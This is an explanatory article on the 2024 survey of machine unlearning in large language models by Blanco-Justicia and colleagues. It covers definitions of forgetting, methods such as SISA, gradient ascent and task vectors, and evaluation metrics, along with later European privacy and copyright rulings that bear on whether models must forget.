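# "Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models": the 2024 survey of unlearning methods by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues

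## What the survey is and why it says models should forget

Digital forgetting means starting with a machine-learning model that has unwanted knowledge or behaviour and producing one that doesn't. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what the model learned about a person or a book is scattered over billions of numbers that also store everything else it learned, so a developer can't just delete a record as in a database. The developer can train a new model without the unwanted text, but that costs about as much as training the first one. Machine unlearning aims to achieve the same goal at lower cost by altering the existing model.

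In April 2024 seven researchers posted *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, a 70-page survey of unlearning methods. Alberto Blanco-Justicia, Najeeb Jebreel, Benet Manzanares-Salor, David Sánchez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer worked at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Spain. Guillem Collell and Kuan Eeik Tan worked at Huawei Technologies Finland Research Center, which also funded the work. The journal *Artificial Intelligence Review* published the survey in 2025 as article 90 of volume 58. Huawei builds language models and so has a commercial interest in alternatives to retraining, but the survey concludes that no existing method forgets reliably, keeps the model useful and runs efficiently all at once.

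### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The scores depend on numbers in the model called weights. Each training step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

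Pre-training does this over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples to teach the model tasks such as summarising or holding a conversation. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the ones they preferred.

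Several definitions and methods of forgetting need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two probability distributions, P and Q, is zero when they agree everywhere, and it grows as Q gives low probability to things that P makes likely. If P gives two candidate tokens 90% and 10%, and Q gives them 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give it as an example of one.

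### Four reasons to forget

Privacy comes first in the survey. Web text is full of personal data, and a model can memorise some of it and repeat it to strangers. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, on certain grounds, to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". This is why the authors want forgetting to be fast, and why they think requests about copyright or bias may be less urgent. They also cite the article's phrase about taking account of "available technology and the cost of implementation" as though it qualified the duty to erase. In the regulation, that phrase applies instead to an organisation's duty to tell other organisations about the request when it has made the data public.

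The second reason is copyright. Models learn from copyrighted books, articles and lyrics, and sometimes reproduce them. According to the survey, a model can answer questions about a novel without infringing copyright, but generating verbatim fragments of it does infringe, although the law permits some quotation.

In the survey, robustness means protection against bad training data, which can enter at every stage. Pre-training text may be false or out of date. Developers often crowdsource fine-tuning examples, so a malicious contributor can add false information, and a rogue annotator can corrupt the rankings used in RLHF. Forgetting would let a developer remove the effects of bad data after training.

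The last motivation is alignment with human values. Uncurated web text contains slurs, stereotypes and incitement, and models trained on it can repeat or even amplify them. "Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models" mentions the strong correlations that researchers have found between the pronouns "he" and "she" and particular careers. The survey takes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI as reference points. It argues that people must be able to correct a model that departs from such values, since the EU guidelines call for human control over models.

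Forgetting fits some of these aims better than others. A developer can find the text that contains a leaked address or a copied lyric, but not the text that taught a model to expect nurses to be women, because that pattern runs through the whole corpus. "Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models" raises this problem when it discusses a technique that splits the training data into parts and retrains only on the affected ones. If a bias is present in every part, the developer has to retrain on all of them.

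### From a list of links to a request to a model

The right to erasure predates chatbots and is most familiar from search engines. On Google's form, applicants list the web addresses, the search queries that lead to them and the reason for removal. If Google agrees, it drops those pages from the relevant results but does not search for other material about the applicant.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues leave open how the right to be forgotten should apply to language models, which have no web addresses for an applicant to list, but they sketch two possibilities. An applicant could supply prompts that make the model reveal private data, much as one supplies search queries to Google. However, a chatbot usually draws each token at random from the probabilities the model computes, so it may be impossible to find a prompt that reliably brings the information out. If the applicant has the document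 in question, testing is easier, because a tester can give the model one part of it and see whether the model produces the rest.

The authors distinguish four types of request by what the model has to lose:

- An item request concerns particular texts. With tables or images an item is a row or a picture, but in language the boundary is vague. A single token means little by itself, so the item may be a sentence or a whole document.
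- A concept request covers everything about a subject, however worded and wherever it appears. The authors' example is an attempt by Eldan and Russinovich in 2023 to make a model forget the Harry Potter books.
- A class request removes a whole category from a classifier, such as one person from a face-recognition system. It makes little sense for a text generator, whose "classes" are the tokens of its vocabulary.
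- A task request removes a skill that fine-tuning taught, such as summarising or writing code.

Google's procedure amounts to an item request. Protecting privacy in the wider sense requires a concept request, because facts about a person appear in many documents and in many wordings. A developer who fulfils only item requests may do exactly what an application asks and still leave the model able to describe the applicant.

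### Exact, approximate and weak forgetting

The survey defines successful forgetting using definitions from older surveys of unlearning. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, which is the part to be forgotten, and $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ the retain set, which is the rest. A learning algorithm $A$ turns data into a model. Training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so two runs on the same data give different models, and $P(A(D))$ is the probability distribution over the possible models. A forgetting algorithm $F$ takes the forget set and the trained model and returns a new model.

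Forgetting is exact if

$$Dist\big(P(F(D_f, A(D))),\; P(A(D_r))\big) = 0$$

that is, if the forgetting algorithm yields each possible model with the same probability as training on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch on $D_r$ passes by definition, because it puts the same distribution on both sides. Approximate forgetting relaxes the condition and allows the distance to be at most some threshold $t$:

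$$Dist\big(P(F(D_f, A(D))),\; P(A(D_r))\big) \le t$$

Weak forgetting applies the comparison only to the model's logits and leaves the weights out of it. The authors describe it in words. If $s_M(x)$ stands for the logits that a model $M$ computes for an input $x$, the condition for every input is

$$Dist\big(P(s_{F(D_f, A(D))}(x)),\; P(s_{A(D_r)}(x))\big) \le t$$

Such a guarantee might be enough where outsiders can query the model but never see its weights.

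One version of approximate forgetting borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result may reveal about any single record. For a sample $z$ and a small number $\epsilon > 0$, forgetting is $\epsilon$-certified if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{\Pr\big(F(z, A(D)) \in T\big)}{\Pr\big(A(D \setminus z) \in T\big)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

The formula printed in the survey omits $T$, so its probabilities don't refer to any event. If $T$ is the set of all models that would complete a certain person's address correctly, then with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the chance that the forgetting algorithm produces such a model must be between roughly 0.90 and 1.11 times the chance that retraining would.

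Blanco-Justicia and colleagues deliberately leave $D$ out of the inputs to $F$. This is realistic, because a company that builds a service on Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta released, has never had Meta's training text but may still have a legal duty to answer erasure requests. Without that text, the company can neither retrain on $D_r$ nor measure how far its altered model is from a retrained one. Most published methods come with no proof of forgetting, and their developers rely on empirical tests instead.

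Meeting these definitions also doesn't guarantee what an applicant wants, because they concern removing particular data rather than the facts it contains. Suppose the forget set holds one web page with someone's home address, and another page in the retain set repeats it. A model retrained without the first page meets the exact standard but may still recite the address.

### Privacy in the weights, copyright in the outputs

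Blanco-Justicia and colleagues base their main practical argument on the difference between privacy and copyright harms. A model breaches someone's privacy when it reveals a fact about them in any words, whereas copyright, as they read it, protects the wording. Trying to extract exact strings from a model can therefore reveal copyright problems but will miss paraphrased privacy breaches.

To prevent copyrighted, biased or toxic output, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues accept any method that fixes what the user sees, including a filter that leaves the model unchanged. For the right to erasure, they want the knowledge removed from the weights, with the strongest guarantee available.

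This argument assumes, without defending the claim, that copyright law covers only a model's outputs, while data protection law also covers what is inside the model. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues are also inconsistent on this point. When discussing the limits of existing methods, they warn that black-box methods, which leave the weights unchanged, might not comply with "privacy and copyright regulations", but later in the same chapter they recommend such methods for copyright. Their account of copyright is also too narrow. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors control over translations and adaptations as well, so a chatbot that produced an unlicensed French version of an English novel could infringe without repeating a sentence of the original.

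### What regulators and courts have decided since

The survey's position on privacy has held up well so far. Its first major test came in December 2024 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, which would place it outside the GDPR. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board answered no, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining anyone's personal data from it, either by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. The assessment has to consider people with direct access to the model, and an output filter doesn't stop someone who has the weights.

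A model that fails this test can still be lawful. The GDPR applies to it, so its developer needs a legal basis, usually a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people in the data. The EDPB listed measures that can help shift this balance in the developer's favor, including output filters and attempts to remove or suppress personal data after training.

Draft guidelines on web scraping from the EDPB (2026) are more explicit. If a model outputs sensitive data that its developer collected unintentionally (on health, ethnicity or political opinion, for example), the developer should, according to the Board, block it immediately, for instance with better filters or limits on certain prompts, and consider unlearning "in the longer term". The Board's reason is that nobody can yet easily delete personal data from a trained model. If unlearning algorithms become able to guarantee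 deletion, they may offer an alternative to filters or retraining. The Board does expect a developer to delete sensitive data when the person concerned asks, if the request plausibly indicates that the GDPR's ban on processing such data applies, but that duty appears in a passage on removing data from the collected datasets. For models that have already been trained, European regulators are, in this draft, accepting for now the kind of remedy that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider insufficient for privacy, even for some of the most delicate data.

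The Board drew this position from an EU court ruling on search engines, and the comparison is open to the same doubt as the survey's. A search engine can act on one person's request about one set of results. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that the operator of a trained model can only filter its output, and that the Board has therefore extended the ruling's leniency to models that lack the feature that justified it.

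Enforcement has not settled whether models must forget personal data. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. The charges, listed in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), were an unreported data breach, no proven legal basis for training on personal data, a deficient privacy policy, no age checks, and failure to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. None concerned a refusal to erase something from a model. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the order because the Garante should have handed the case over when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) notes that the judge never examined the alleged infringements.

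Later events have weakened the survey's argument on copyright. GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors, which ChatGPT reproduced largely verbatim in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on the main claims. According to AFP's *German court rules against OpenAI in copyright case* (2025), the court said that "both the memorisation in the language models and the reproduction" in the outputs infringe copyright. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains that a work counts as stored if someone can make it perceptible again with suitable tools, even if it is stored as weights. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, an exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to assemble a training set, but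 not the training itself.

The court therefore ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany and to stop reproducing them. A filter would satisfy only the second requirement. The ruling is more consistent with the survey's emphasis on verbatim text, since the judges inferred memorisation from the length and closeness of the matches. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the ruling is not final.

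A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in a case about an image generator. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself for lack of evidence that any had taken place in the UK. The remaining question was whether importing and distributing the model's weights in the UK amounted to dealing in an infringing copy (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing can be an infringing copy, but held that a model "which does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not one (quoted in Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

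The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they rest on different facts. The Munich judges found that the model contained the lyrics, while the London judge proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion held no copies. An English court would face different facts if a model had demonstrably memorised a text. Together, the cases suggest that what a developer owes a copyright holder may depend on what the model has memorised. There is nothing to remove from the weights if it has memorised nothing, but if it can recite the work, under the Munich reasoning the developer would need to change the weights, which is the remedy the survey reserves for privacy.

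Getty's appeal could change even that. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to challenge her reading of "infringing copy", a point with "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reported. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of a work, if making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. If the Court of Appeal agrees, liability will depend on how a developer made the weights, and unlearning a work afterwards might not remove it.

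## Methods that change all of a model's weights, some of them, or none

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues sort 22 unlearning methods by where they make changes. Global weight modification may alter every weight in the model, while local weight modification alters only a chosen subset. Architecture modification adds layers or transformations to the model, and input/output modification changes the prompts or filters the answers without changing the model. The table summarizes the survey's ratings of individual methods.

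| Family | Methods | Guarantee of forgetting | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global weight modification | 8 | Approximate, except one exact | Mostly high | Gradient ascent: training in reverse on the unwanted text |
| Local weight modification | 5 | Approximate | Medium to high | DEPN: silencing neurons that hold private data |
| Architecture modification | 5 | Weak, in two cases "weak/no" | Low to medium | EUL: an extra layer trained for each request |
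| Input/output modification | 4 | Weak | Mostly low | In-context unlearning: misleading examples in the prompt |

### Changing every weight

The one exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021. It organises the original training so that retraining after a deletion takes little computation. The developer divides the training data into shards that don't overlap, and each shard into slices. The developer then trains a separate model on each shard, one slice after another, and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after every slice. To produce an answer, the system runs all the models and combines their predictions.

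Suppose there are 10 shards of 5 slices each, and someone asks the developer to delete a document in slice 4 of shard 7. Nine of the ten models never saw the document and can stay as they are. For shard 7, the developer removes the document, loads the checkpoint saved after slice 3, and retrains on slices 4 and 5. If the slices are equal in size and training passes through each once, retraining covers 2 of 50 slices, or 4% of the original work. The new model doesn't depend on the document, so the forgetting is exact.

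However, every answer requires running ten models, and the developer must store 50 checkpoints, which take up 700 gigabytes for models with 7 billion weights at two bytes each. A handful of deletion requests can also fall in different shards, which removes most of the saving in retraining. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion, but each model then learns from less data and the combined answers get worse. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that SISA is not very practical for large language models.

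Gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues applied to language models in 2022, needs only the trained model and the forget set. It is ordinary training run backwards. For a text made of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_x(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Training normally lowers this loss. To make the model forget, the developer averages it over the forget set and takes steps that raise it:

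$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here the gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. For a single token the loss is $-\ln p$, which is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The loss can therefore more than double after the token is already unlikely to appear. The slope of the loss with respect to the token's logit has size $1-p$, so ordinary training slows down as the model approaches certainty, while gradient ascent pushes hardest once the model has already forgotten. Because the model uses the same weights for all other text, it can lose its ability to use language altogether. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge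 Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, prove a similar result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, where the gradient stays above a positive constant under gradient ascent and the process never settles.

Jang and colleagues found that forgetting many texts at once does more damage than forgetting them in sequence, but Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that forgetting in sequence also causes problems. They used negative preference optimization (NPO), a later variant of gradient ascent whose steps shrink as training goes on, to make a model forget five groups of questions and answers about invented authors, one group after another. Before they reached a group, the model had already partly forgotten it, and forgetting it then harmed the model's other abilities more than forgetting it alone would have.

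Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to contain the damage by adding two terms. Their method minimises a weighted sum that can be written as

$$-w_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+w_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}+w_3\,D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{original}}\,\|\,P_\theta\big)$$

The first term of the loss is gradient ascent on the forget set. The second trains the model to give random answers to the forget prompts, so that it has a target to move towards. The third keeps the new model's predictions on normal text close to the original's. Combining the three achieves a better balance between forgetting and usefulness, according to Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, but requires many passes over the data.

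Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment also gives the model something to say instead. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model further on the books. Tokens whose probability rises sharply in this copy are the ones that depend on knowing the books.
2. Replace distinctive expressions with generic ones, such as an ordinary name for a character's. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 propose the replacements.
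3. Fine-tune the original model on the books' text, with the generic alternatives as the correct next tokens.

Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama 2-7B for about one GPU-hour and claimed to have removed all knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Scores on common benchmarks barely changed, but the claim was too strong. The altered model could still name Hogwarts when asked to list fictional schools, and Shi and colleagues later found that models treated this way could still output related copyrighted content. The approach also suits fantasy novels unusually well because they have many invented names to replace. Non-fiction has fewer, and developers often want the model to forget an idea instead.

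### Changing some of the weights

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron computes an activation, a number that measures how strongly the current text triggers it. It then multiplies its value vector, a fixed list of weights, by the activation and adds the result to the layer's output. Much research suggests that models store facts mainly in these value vectors.

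DEPN, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2023, rests on the assumption that certain neurons hold private information. To find them, it raises a neuron's activation in small steps from zero to its actual value and adds up how strongly the probability of the private text responds. Neurons with high totals count as "privacy neurons", and DEPN sets their activations to zero, which has the same effect as deleting their value vectors. This requires no fine-tuning. As the forget set grows, though, DEPN zeroes out more neurons and the model gets noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues tested it only on names and phone numbers, with BERT, a model of 110 million weights that fills in missing words. *SIMU* (2025) notes that most work of this kind used such models, and that whether it transfers to models that write text token by token remains largely unexplored.

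Task vectors, from Ilharco and colleagues (2022), use plain arithmetic. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, for example toxic comments, so that the copy becomes more toxic. The task vector is the difference between the two sets of weights, and subtracting it moves the original model the opposite way:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}-\lambda\tau$$

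If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, its entry in $\tau$ is 0.08, and with $\lambda=0.5$ the new weight is $0.50 - 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.46$. The fine-tuning step lowers a loss that can't fall below zero, so it avoids the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider task vectors suitable for broad behaviours but not for individual facts or token sequences. Wuerkaixi and colleagues later eased this limitation by adapting the technique to streams of deletion requests, such as those from users closing their accounts on a website. They added a mask that directs different requests to different weights. Their method kept over 95% of the model's usefulness, while some competing methods lost all of it.

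### Adding layers or changing the prompt

EUL, by Chen and Yang (2023), inserts an unlearning layer after the model's feed-forward parts. The original weights stay frozen while the new layer learns to diverge from the old model's predictions on the forget set and match them on other data. Anyone who can remove the layer can recover the old model, so EUL is poorly suited to erasure requests. Two other methods apply SISA's sharding only to added components. In tests of text classification with BERT, SISA reached 83.3% accuracy in 1,732.7 seconds. SISA-A, which trains small inserted modules called adapters, reached 80.7% in 145.7 seconds, about twelve times faster. The experiments did not test whether the models had forgotten anything.

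In-context unlearning, from Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023), works entirely through the prompt. Suppose a model should forget a film review that was labelled "positive" in its training data. The operator puts that review at the start of the prompt with the label "negative", adds several other reviews with correct labels, and asks about a new review. The false label is meant to cancel the original's influence, while the correct ones limit side effects. The technique sometimes outperformed methods that change the weights, but Pawelczyk and colleagues tested it only on classification, where there is a label to flip. It is awkward for privacy because the operator must keep the record and include it with every query to simulate forgetting it.

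### Do global methods forget more thoroughly?

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues write that global methods offer a stronger guarantee than the other families, but their ratings hardly support this in the comparison with local methods. They rate seven of the eight global methods and all five local ones "approximate". The exception, SISA, is exact because it retrains without the forgotten data, not because of how many weights it changes. Even "approximate" is generous, because most of these methods have no proven limit on how far the result can be from a retrained model.

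The boundary between global and local methods is also blurred. Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so subtracting a task vector can too. By the survey's own definition, task vectors therefore count as global, as does F-Learning, which subtracts old knowledge in the same way before teaching the model new facts. Reclassifying both would leave only three local methods.

A method that can change every weight may still leave the stored knowledge intact. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used two common fine-tuning methods to train LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each. They then restored parts of the original model, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the old answers returned, on a scale where 1 means full recovery. Restoring the original value vectors recovered almost nothing (below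 0.001), so changes to them could not explain the apparent forgetting. Restoring the activations in the last two or three layers brought recovery to 0.8 or above. Fine-tuning had mostly changed how the models retrieved the knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself.

### Does it help to choose the right weights?

A precise change might remove knowledge that broad changes leave behind, and the most encouraging result comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). *Mechanistic Unlearning* compared several ways of choosing which parts of a model to retrain, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Causal tracing, a common technique, picks the parts with the greatest effect on the model's answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the "lookup layers", where the model first connects an athlete's name with a sport, by training simple classifiers to read the sport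 from the model's activations. They retrained the chosen parts to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, then tried to undo the edit by retraining the model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. Up to 63% of the old knowledge came back with causal tracing, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers.

This experiment mainly tested replacing facts rather than deleting them. Relearning also revealed a difference between the techniques on only one task. On another, relearning was too easy whichever parts of the model the techniques had edited, and on the rest it was too hard.

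Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They first used each of three published localization methods to select the 10% of value vectors most relevant to the forget set, and compared these with a random 10%. Random selection scored higher on both models, on a measure that combines forgetting and retention over the whole run. The margin was clear on OLMo2-7B (0.582 against 0.542 for the best method) and negligible on LLaMA3.1-8B (0.529 against 0.525).

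To test whether those methods had simply picked the wrong place, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right one. They trained a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set while allowing only a random 10% of value vectors to change. They then ran four unlearning methods, either on those vectors or on a different random 10%. Targeting the true location made no significant difference in any of the 16 comparisons, with every p-value above 0.3. On LLaMA with NPO, for instance, the wrong region scored 0.625 and the right one 0.619. Five runs per setting could be too few to detect a small benefit, but a large one should have been visible.

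The two findings are compatible, because Lee and colleagues scored forgetting and retention without testing whether the knowledge could come back. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did test that in *LACUNA*. They planted invented people's personal data in models with 1 and 7 billion weights, dividing the people into six groups and confining each group's data to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored how well each method's changes singled out the weights holding the forget set, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method given the true locations scored 0.915.

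The oracle also forgot well with a simple objective that combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. To see whether the data would resurface, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the altered models on other people's details and queried them repeatedly. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, resisted leaking phone numbers and driver's licences just as well, even though its targeting of weights was nearly random. The main comparison also lacks the control used by Lee and colleagues, which applied the same objective to an equal number of wrong weights, so the oracle's advantage may not come from location alone.

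Results from direct deletion agree with those from the oracle. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located value vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but destroying them removed the associated knowledge and made it harder for attackers to extract.

But finding where a fact is stored doesn't show where best to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted 36 facts in known sets of weights. Their localization score identified the storage site almost perfectly (0.981 on the same scale from chance to perfect), yet the site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of the 36. LoRA, an adapter that adds small trainable matrices to the model, gave the better result for 35, so always choosing it would have worked far better than following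 the score.

Qian and colleagues suggest selecting weights by the predicted effect of updating them, favouring those with more expected forgetting and less expected damage. With the NPO and SimNPO objectives, this method beat ten other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. With another objective, some of the other methods still did better.

Precise targeting looks more promising for making forgetting last than for limiting side effects. So far, the best evidence comes from facts that researchers planted or layers they identified by hand, and ordinary training may spread a fact much more widely. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who expect to train on sensitive data might confine what the model learns from it to chosen weights from the start.

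### Exact forgetting with a training log

The most literal form of exact forgetting also depends on preparation. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, describes a system that logs, for each small batch in training, which examples the model saw, the random seed, the learning rate and the position in the run. To delete an example, the operator returns to the last checkpoint before its first use and replays the log from there, replacing the example with a blank given zero weight. X deleted a random 5% of the examples from the training of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and obtained a model bit-for-bit identical to one trained separately without them. X got the same result with a model of about a billion weights after deleting 400 of 4,000 examples.

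Replay uses only one model, so it avoids SISA's weaker ensemble, but deletion still takes a lot of computation. If 400 deleted examples lie at random positions in a single training pass, there is about a 98% chance that at least one falls in the first 1% of it, and the operator must replay nearly everything after that point. Replay also can't be used on a model whose developer kept no such log, which rules out most existing models. It gives the identical result only on the same hardware and software.

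X also lists newer exact methods that confine deletable data to small trainable components. These methods give reason to doubt the survey's "weak/no" rating for SISA-A. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues correctly object that SISA-A can't forget what the base model learned in pre-training. But if a record appeared only in the fine-tuning data, retraining the affected adapter without it removes it as completely as SISA would.

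### Which method to use when

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues recommend input/output modification as a quick fix, which an operator can set up without knowing how the model works inside. They suggest local modification or fine-tuning in the medium term, and in the long term retraining from scratch without the problematic data, which developers often do once new data arrives and the old data goes out of date. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping follow a similar order for sensitive data. Fine-tuning covers most of the global methods, so the medium-term advice makes little distinction between global and local ones.

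These recommendations are compromises, since the survey found no method that meets all its aims at once. SISA forgets exactly but needs too much computing and memory. Methods that work through prompts are light and preserve the model's abilities, but the unwanted behaviour may still appear. Replay doesn't require the model to be an ensemble, as SISA does, but scattered requests can still take almost as much computing as retraining.

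## Datasets and metrics for testing whether a model has forgotten

Where a method comes without a proof of forgetting, its developers have to test the altered model. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues write that a proper test generally needs three datasets:

- The forgetting training set holds the examples that the unlearning method works on.
- The forgetting test set holds other examples of the same unwanted knowledge, which the method never sees.
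- The retaining test set covers what the model should still be able to do.

If the rate of harmful answers after unlearning is much lower on the training set than on the test set, the forgetting is superficial. For example, a model might give harmful answers to 60% of the prompts in both sets before unlearning, then to 5% of the training set and 45% of the test set afterwards. This model has mostly learned to avoid particular prompts, and a slight rewording may bring the harmful answers back.

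The choice of data depends on what the model should forget. Yao and colleagues took harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared results on its training and test portions. For toxic language, researchers have used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings that can lead a model to write something abusive. WinoBias tests for gender bias with sentences that pair occupations and pronouns. For private information, Wu and colleagues used the internal emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. Two groups used the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model to forget everything about the series, while Yao and colleagues targeted the text of the first book.

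When the target is toxicity, researchers score the model's output with a second model trained to recognise toxic text. For gender bias, they check whether "he" and "she" are equally likely after a given occupation. To test what the model has retained, they use either general benchmarks or material close to what it should forget, since performance on that material is likely to drop first. Pochinkov and Schoots, for example, removed a model's ability to write Python and tested it on other code.

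### Measuring what a model remembers of a text

When the target is a particular text, a common measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

which is the exponential of the average loss per token. If every token gets a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Unusually low perplexity suggests that the model knows the text, although stock phrases also score low.

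Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used two more direct measures. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly as its first choice:

$$\mathrm{MA}(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})=x_t\}$$

(Jang and colleagues print the sum as running from 1 to $T-1$, which would skip the last token and include the first, for which the model has nothing to go on.) Extraction likelihood instead lets the model continue the text by itself from every possible starting point:

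$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x)=\frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n}\mathrm{Overlap}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{<t}),\,x_{\ge t}\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_{<t})$ is the model's continuation, and the overlap is the share of the continuation's runs of $n$ tokens that also occur in the real remainder. Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10 and used texts of 200 tokens. They count a text as forgotten once both scores are no higher than the model's averages on texts it never saw in training. Zero would be the wrong target because a model can correctly predict many words of a new text.

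Both measures depend on exact wording. Suppose each word in "Ana Ruiz was born in Paris" is a token. If the model correctly predicts only "in" out of the five words after "Ana", its memorization accuracy is 0.2. If it continues "Ana Ruiz was born" with "in the", the overlap for $n=2$ is zero for that prefix, because "in the" shares no two-word sequence with "in Paris". Under Jang and colleagues' rule, the sentence counts as forgotten if it scores lower than unseen texts on both measures. But the model may still reveal the birthplace by answering "in the City of Light" when asked where Ana Ruiz was born.

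Blanco-Justicia and colleagues use a similar example to criticise how researchers match tests to aims. Wu and colleagues treated names and phone numbers in the Enron emails as exact strings, although privacy calls for a concept request. Eldan and Russinovich used a concept request for copyrighted novels, which Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider excessive because they read copyright narrowly.

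Later experiments support the first complaint. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 unlearning methods on reworded questions, alternative names and reversed relations. For instance, a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also be unable to name Prince William's father. The methods generally removed the exact expressions but left the models able to give paraphrased answers. Wang and colleagues also propose their own method to fix this, so they had a reason to look for the weakness.

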